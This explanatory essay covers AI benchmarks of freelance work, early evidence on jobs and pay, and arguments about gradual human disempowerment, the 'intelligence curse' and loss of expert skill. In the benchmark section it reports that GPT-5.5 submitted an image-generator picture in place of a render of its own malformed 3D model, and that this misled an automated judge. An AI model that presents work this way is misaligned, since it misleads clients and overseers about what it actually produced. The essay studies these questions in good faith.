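The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan for a bathroom. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The best system at launch succeeded on about six projects, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on about 38. Import AI (2026) dates the later result to July 2026 and gives an early figure of 16.1%.

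Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. Early systems had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer set-up that allows up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. Those three scores are better evidence of progress between models, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

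### Why the scores are so far apart

GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores differ widely even for the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on the first and 2.5% on the second, though it ran at a lower effort setting on the second. Both tests also have human judges compare the model's work with a professional's.

Brand and Burnham suggest that freelance projects are harder for models because they take people longer and because models are weaker at producing images, sound and video than text. Later results support only the second reason, and the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long freelancers had taken, models did no worse on the long ones. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music.

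An early analysis of failed projects also supports this. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failures to be of poor quality, often comparing them to a child's work, and 35.7% to be incomplete. Other failures included a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Successes were more common in audio editing, logos, report writing and data retrieval, and the last two are much closer to GDPval's tasks.

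Software may also limit the models' performance. Freelancers often use Photoshop or specialised design programs, while the models worked on a Linux computer with free alternatives. GDPval's tasks need little more than a document, a spreadsheet or a web search, and each comes with all the necessary instructions. Anyone who assigns such work in an office has to gather that information first.

People save a much larger share of their work at the higher of the two scores. Suppose someone spends an hour checking each piece of AI work, catches every failure and redoes it from scratch. At a 74% success rate, a seven-hour task takes that person an average of 1 + 0.26 × 7 ≈ 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. At 15.8%, a 29-hour project takes about 25.4 hours, a saving of 12%. Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each success would cost about $950, while clients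 paid the freelancers about $600 on average. Its actual spending was lower because most projects did not reach the limit.

Checking a model's work is hard to hand over to another model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human judges on older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% when people scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 included an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator rather than by rendering its own malformed 3D model. To spot this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in design software.

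Neither score measures the percentage of jobs that AI can do. Like the business cases described earlier, both tests give a model one set of instructions and collect one result. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with clients, and projects whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

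### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

The clearest sign of an effect on employment in the United States is among young workers. In their August 2026 research update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

A gap like this would appear even if employment in exposed jobs stayed the same while employment in the comparison group grew by 23%, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs. The pattern fits the bottleneck models, because beginners often do the well-defined tasks that AI handles best, while experienced staff check work and deal with exceptions. But if companies stop hiring beginners, they may later run short of experienced people.

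Remote work is another possible explanation. Jobs done entirely on a computer are highly exposed to AI, but people can also do many of them from home. Companies may hire fewer beginners for remote jobs because beginners are harder to train at a distance, or they may hire cheaper staff abroad. Separating the effects of AI from those of remote work requires comparing remote jobs with different levels of exposure to AI, which is difficult because few computer-based jobs have low exposure.

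Freelance markets react faster than ordinary employment because clients make a new hiring decision for each project. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers across nearly 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Education, work history, client ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

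If AI can make up for a lack of skill, clients may care less about skill, which would reduce the reward for expertise. Profiles could also have become less informative because freelancers use AI to write them. That explanation works less well for client ratings and past jobs, which are harder to embellish.

Upwork (2026) reports gains in other parts of the same market. Contracts for AI-assisted creative work grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. Lower prices seem to have brought in many more customers, although more freelancers may now share the money. Earnings for freelancers doing more complex work with AI rose by 45%. Upwork makes its money from freelancing, so it has an interest in presenting AI as good for freelancers. But its figures do not contradict the UCLA study, because demand can fall in the categories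 most exposed to AI while new work appears elsewhere.

Some workers are moving into new tasks without changing jobs. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that people use AI for tasks outside their normal occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their AI use. A designer who can now write simple software is more useful to an employer, but also competes with programmers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both studies come from a company that sells AI to workers and their employers.

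Most US firms do not yet use AI. Census survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026 show adoption rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. Most firms in a recent survey of nearly 6,000 executives also reported little measurable effect from AI so far, according to the economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork. Widespread job losses would therefore be surprising at this stage, even if current models could do far more of the work than firms give them.

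### How far the figures support a forecast

The same measurements can support very different predictions. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 13 percentage points between October 2025 and July 2026, and another 13 points over the same length of time would take it to 29%. But progress on benchmarks often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds rose about sevenfold, from 6 successes against 234 failures to 38 against 202, and another sevenfold rise would take the score to about 58%. Two results are too few to show whether progress is linear or S-shaped, especially since the tools and budgets changed between them.

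Forecasts of employment and pay also need assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, how much more of a service customers buy when it becomes cheaper, and how much computing the work takes. In the economic models, as long as some necessary tasks still need people, pay should rise for those who do them, as Upwork reports for complex work. If AI starts to do those tasks too, pay for experienced workers should stop rising and then move towards the cost of the computing that could replace them. A fall in pay only for beginners would be consistent with either some tasks always needing people or AI starting to take those tasks over.

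## What breadth implies for people's social standing

Work gives people more than pay. Others come to them for advice, employers and governments have reasons to keep them content, and many people feel more worthwhile for having a skill. Distinguishing between being needed, being valued and having power helps show which of these benefits AI threatens. A person is needed if others would lose something without that person's work, valued if others care about the person or what they do for its own sake, and powerful if they can change what others do.

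People can be valued or have power without their work being needed. Parents value a newborn baby, who does no work and has no power, and pensioners in a democracy have power through their votes, although few employers need them. Being needed protects people mainly when they can withhold their work by quitting, striking or refusing orders. Plantation owners, for example, needed enslaved workers but treated them brutally.

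### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. People influence large institutions explicitly, through voting and choosing what to buy, but also implicitly, because the institutions can't run without them. For example, a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey.

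The economy, culture and the state all depend on people. Companies need workers, who are also their customers. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that left its followers unable to feed themselves would tend to die out with them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did the work, produced the culture and staffed the government, all three could keep running while responding less and less to what people want.

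People normally use one system to correct another. Voters demand labour laws when companies treat workers badly, and workers' wages pay for newspapers and political campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these corrections will fail if people's influence weakens in all these systems at once. Each step towards that could still look sensible to whoever takes it. For example, a company that lets AI choose its suppliers may get better prices than its rivals.

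### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the position of those in charge. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes gains from good schools and reliable courts, which make them more productive. If AI did the work, that spending would no longer pay for itself. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that anyone powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

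They compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil sales has more reason to build roads to the port than to educate its citizens.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that people can fare very differently under autocrats with similar resource income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite for this comparison, think rulers spend more on welfare when they fear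 a revolt.

Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and they expect that to rise towards the share that resource-rich states get from oil or mining. But by their figures, Norway, one of the best places in the world to live, gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the poorest countries, gets about a third from mining. This indicator therefore can't show which way a country is heading.

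A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The reply cites historical work on how a state's income shapes its government. Peru, for instance, grew rich in the 19th century by selling guano (seabird droppings) as fertiliser. The money let it abolish a regressive tax in 1855, but it also let the government borrow heavily and avoid building a modern tax system. This example makes it plausible that a state's income affects how it governs, but doesn't show how strong the effect would be elsewhere.

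Countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil seem to have avoided the political damage, according to a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite. Similarly, in a model Princeton University describes, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse. This is encouraging for rich democracies, which would already have educated populations and working courts when advanced AI arrived. But an educated population may protect a country partly because its people can earn a living in other industries, and a general substitute for human work would remove that protection. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI may keep improving.

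### Whether ownership, taxes and votes would be enough

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that people would lose economic power altogether. People own the companies, chips and land, so the income would go to them, and AI systems could invest it on their behalf. If AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax it. Davidson agrees that this could leave a few owners with most of the wealth. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether those few would also lose control, a question that would matter less to everyone else.

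To spread ownership, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, make them invest it and let them spend only the returns. At a 4% return, a grant of $500,000 would pay $20,000 a year. Norway's oil fund, one of the most successful resource funds in history, holds more than $300,000 per person. At the same rate, that would yield about $12,000 a year, too little to replace most Norwegians' wages.

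People replying to Davidson point out that such a scheme would make people far more dependent on the state, which enforces property rights and collects the taxes. If the state seized people's investments, someone who earns $40,000 from work and $4,000 from investments would lose about 9% of their income, while someone who lives entirely on investments would lose all of it. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that doesn't.

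People can still vote when they stop working, and the political influence of pensioners shows that they can also keep a share of national income. But most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves, so they have reasons to support pensions. The owners of an automated economy might not identify with the people they were supporting.

A vote or a title can also outlast the power that once came with it. One commenter notes that British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he has little say in how the government spends them. Another objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and later monarchs gave up powers partly because they knew this. The example shows that people tend to notice when formal authority becomes empty, and to fight over it.

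Davidson expects the leaders of a few powerful states and companies to notice too, and to agree on limits with the help of truthful AI advisers. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* is less hopeful, because rivals may fail to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperation, and some leaders might accept a century of wealth and power even if AI took over their domain afterwards.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes a broader version of the objection that people fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that slows it, such as mass political movements. Conflict might start well before AI can do most work. An expectation of mass unemployment could change politics before any occurred, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

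This is a serious gap in the forecast of a smooth decline, but resistance may fail. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts easier to suppress too. The best time to protect people's influence is therefore probably while their work still matters, which weakens Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with the problem as it emerges. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive and to spread control of AI widely, so that institutions keep a reason to invest in people.

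### Usefulness and worth

Some philosophers think people could live well without being useful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that paid work makes many people's lives worse and that they could find meaning in other pursuits, including games. A good game of chess can be an achievement even though it produces nothing anyone needs. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still play the game and watch human champions.

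Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In his "solved world", technology is better than people at everything they do to get a result, including many things they do outside work. Exercise would have no practical purpose if a pill kept everyone fit, and a machine might be better than parents at soothing their child. Bostrom thinks pleasure, rich experience and activities people enjoy for their own sake would remain, along with purposes they set for themselves or one another.

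This may not satisfy everyone. Danaher himself, with Sven Nyholm, has warned of an "achievement gap" when machines take over the parts of work that people could be proud of. A doctor who wants to cure a disease wants patients to recover, and a game about curing disease doesn't offer that. Drago and Laine also worry about ambition, and ask why people would care what a human stranger had made if AI systems were better poets and philosophers than anyone alive.

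Chess suggests that some people would still care, though few players make a living from it. Even if the philosophers are right about worth, the concern about power remains. Someone could spend a happy life on games and friendships while depending completely on whoever owned the machines.

### When people know a human made it

Experiments show that people can value art more when they believe a human made it, even if they can't see any difference. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures but labelled some of them as human work. People liked the pictures labelled as human work more, and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more. Quality could not explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

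The preference for human work can reverse when the work isn't labelled. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found that non-expert readers could not reliably tell AI-generated poems from those of famous poets, and rated the AI poems more favourably on average. Artists who want to benefit from the preference would therefore need a way to prove that they made their work themselves. People rating work in an experiment also don't have to pay for it. A customer who slightly prefers a human illustrator may still choose the machine if it costs a hundredth as much.

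The preference probably matters most where the person is part of what the customer wants, as when someone goes to a concert to hear a friend play. Few people care as much about who prepares their tax return.

### Skill and the standing of experts

Experts owe part of their standing to scarcity. Drago and Laine observe that exceptional talent is hard to buy today because it is rare, outsiders struggle to judge it, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. A company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as it could afford. Investors would then need talented people less, and people who start without money would lose one of their main routes to influence. In the Upwork study described earlier, freelancers' qualifications and ratings became slightly less useful for predicting whom clients hired, which may be an early sign of this change.

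Experts can also lose skill by relying on machines. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors within months, and a missed adenoma can become cancer. But the study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the same doctors may have found more adenomas when they used the AI.

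Evidence about general chatbots is weaker. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey can't show that AI made anyone less capable, because participants judged their own thinking and may have trusted AI more on easy tasks that need little thought.

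Losing skills could weaken people's power as well as their work. A minister who cannot judge an AI system's advice can reject it but has no good basis for doing so. The same is true of a patient whose doctor no longer knows how to check the system's advice. Expectations could make this worse. If students believe a profession has no future, fewer will train for it, and society will depend on machines in that field even if the students were wrong about what the machines could do.

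### One general network or many narrow ones

The colonoscopy system did only one task, so loss of skill doesn't require a general network. Neither does a preference for human-made work. The shift in power that Drago and Laine fear can also begin with something narrow. Oil gave the rulers of Equatorial Guinea an income that didn't depend on their citizens' work, even though oil couldn't do that work. Drago and Laine also give the example of bronze weapons, which were so scarce that a small warrior elite could dominate everyone else. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers could arm large armies, which spread power more widely.

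The stronger claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* does depend on breadth. When a machine replaces people in one occupation, institutions still need them as nurses, soldiers or taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think advanced AI differs from earlier automation because it could replace people in nearly all of these roles. A thousand narrow systems that together covered the same roles would weaken people's position just as much, so total coverage matters more than the number of networks.

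If ministers, editors and investors all took advice from copies of one network, a bias in its weights could push government, culture and markets in the same direction, and its owner would have influence over all three. If the network's skills transferred well between tasks, it might also learn new occupations almost as soon as they appeared, which would leave people less time to adapt.
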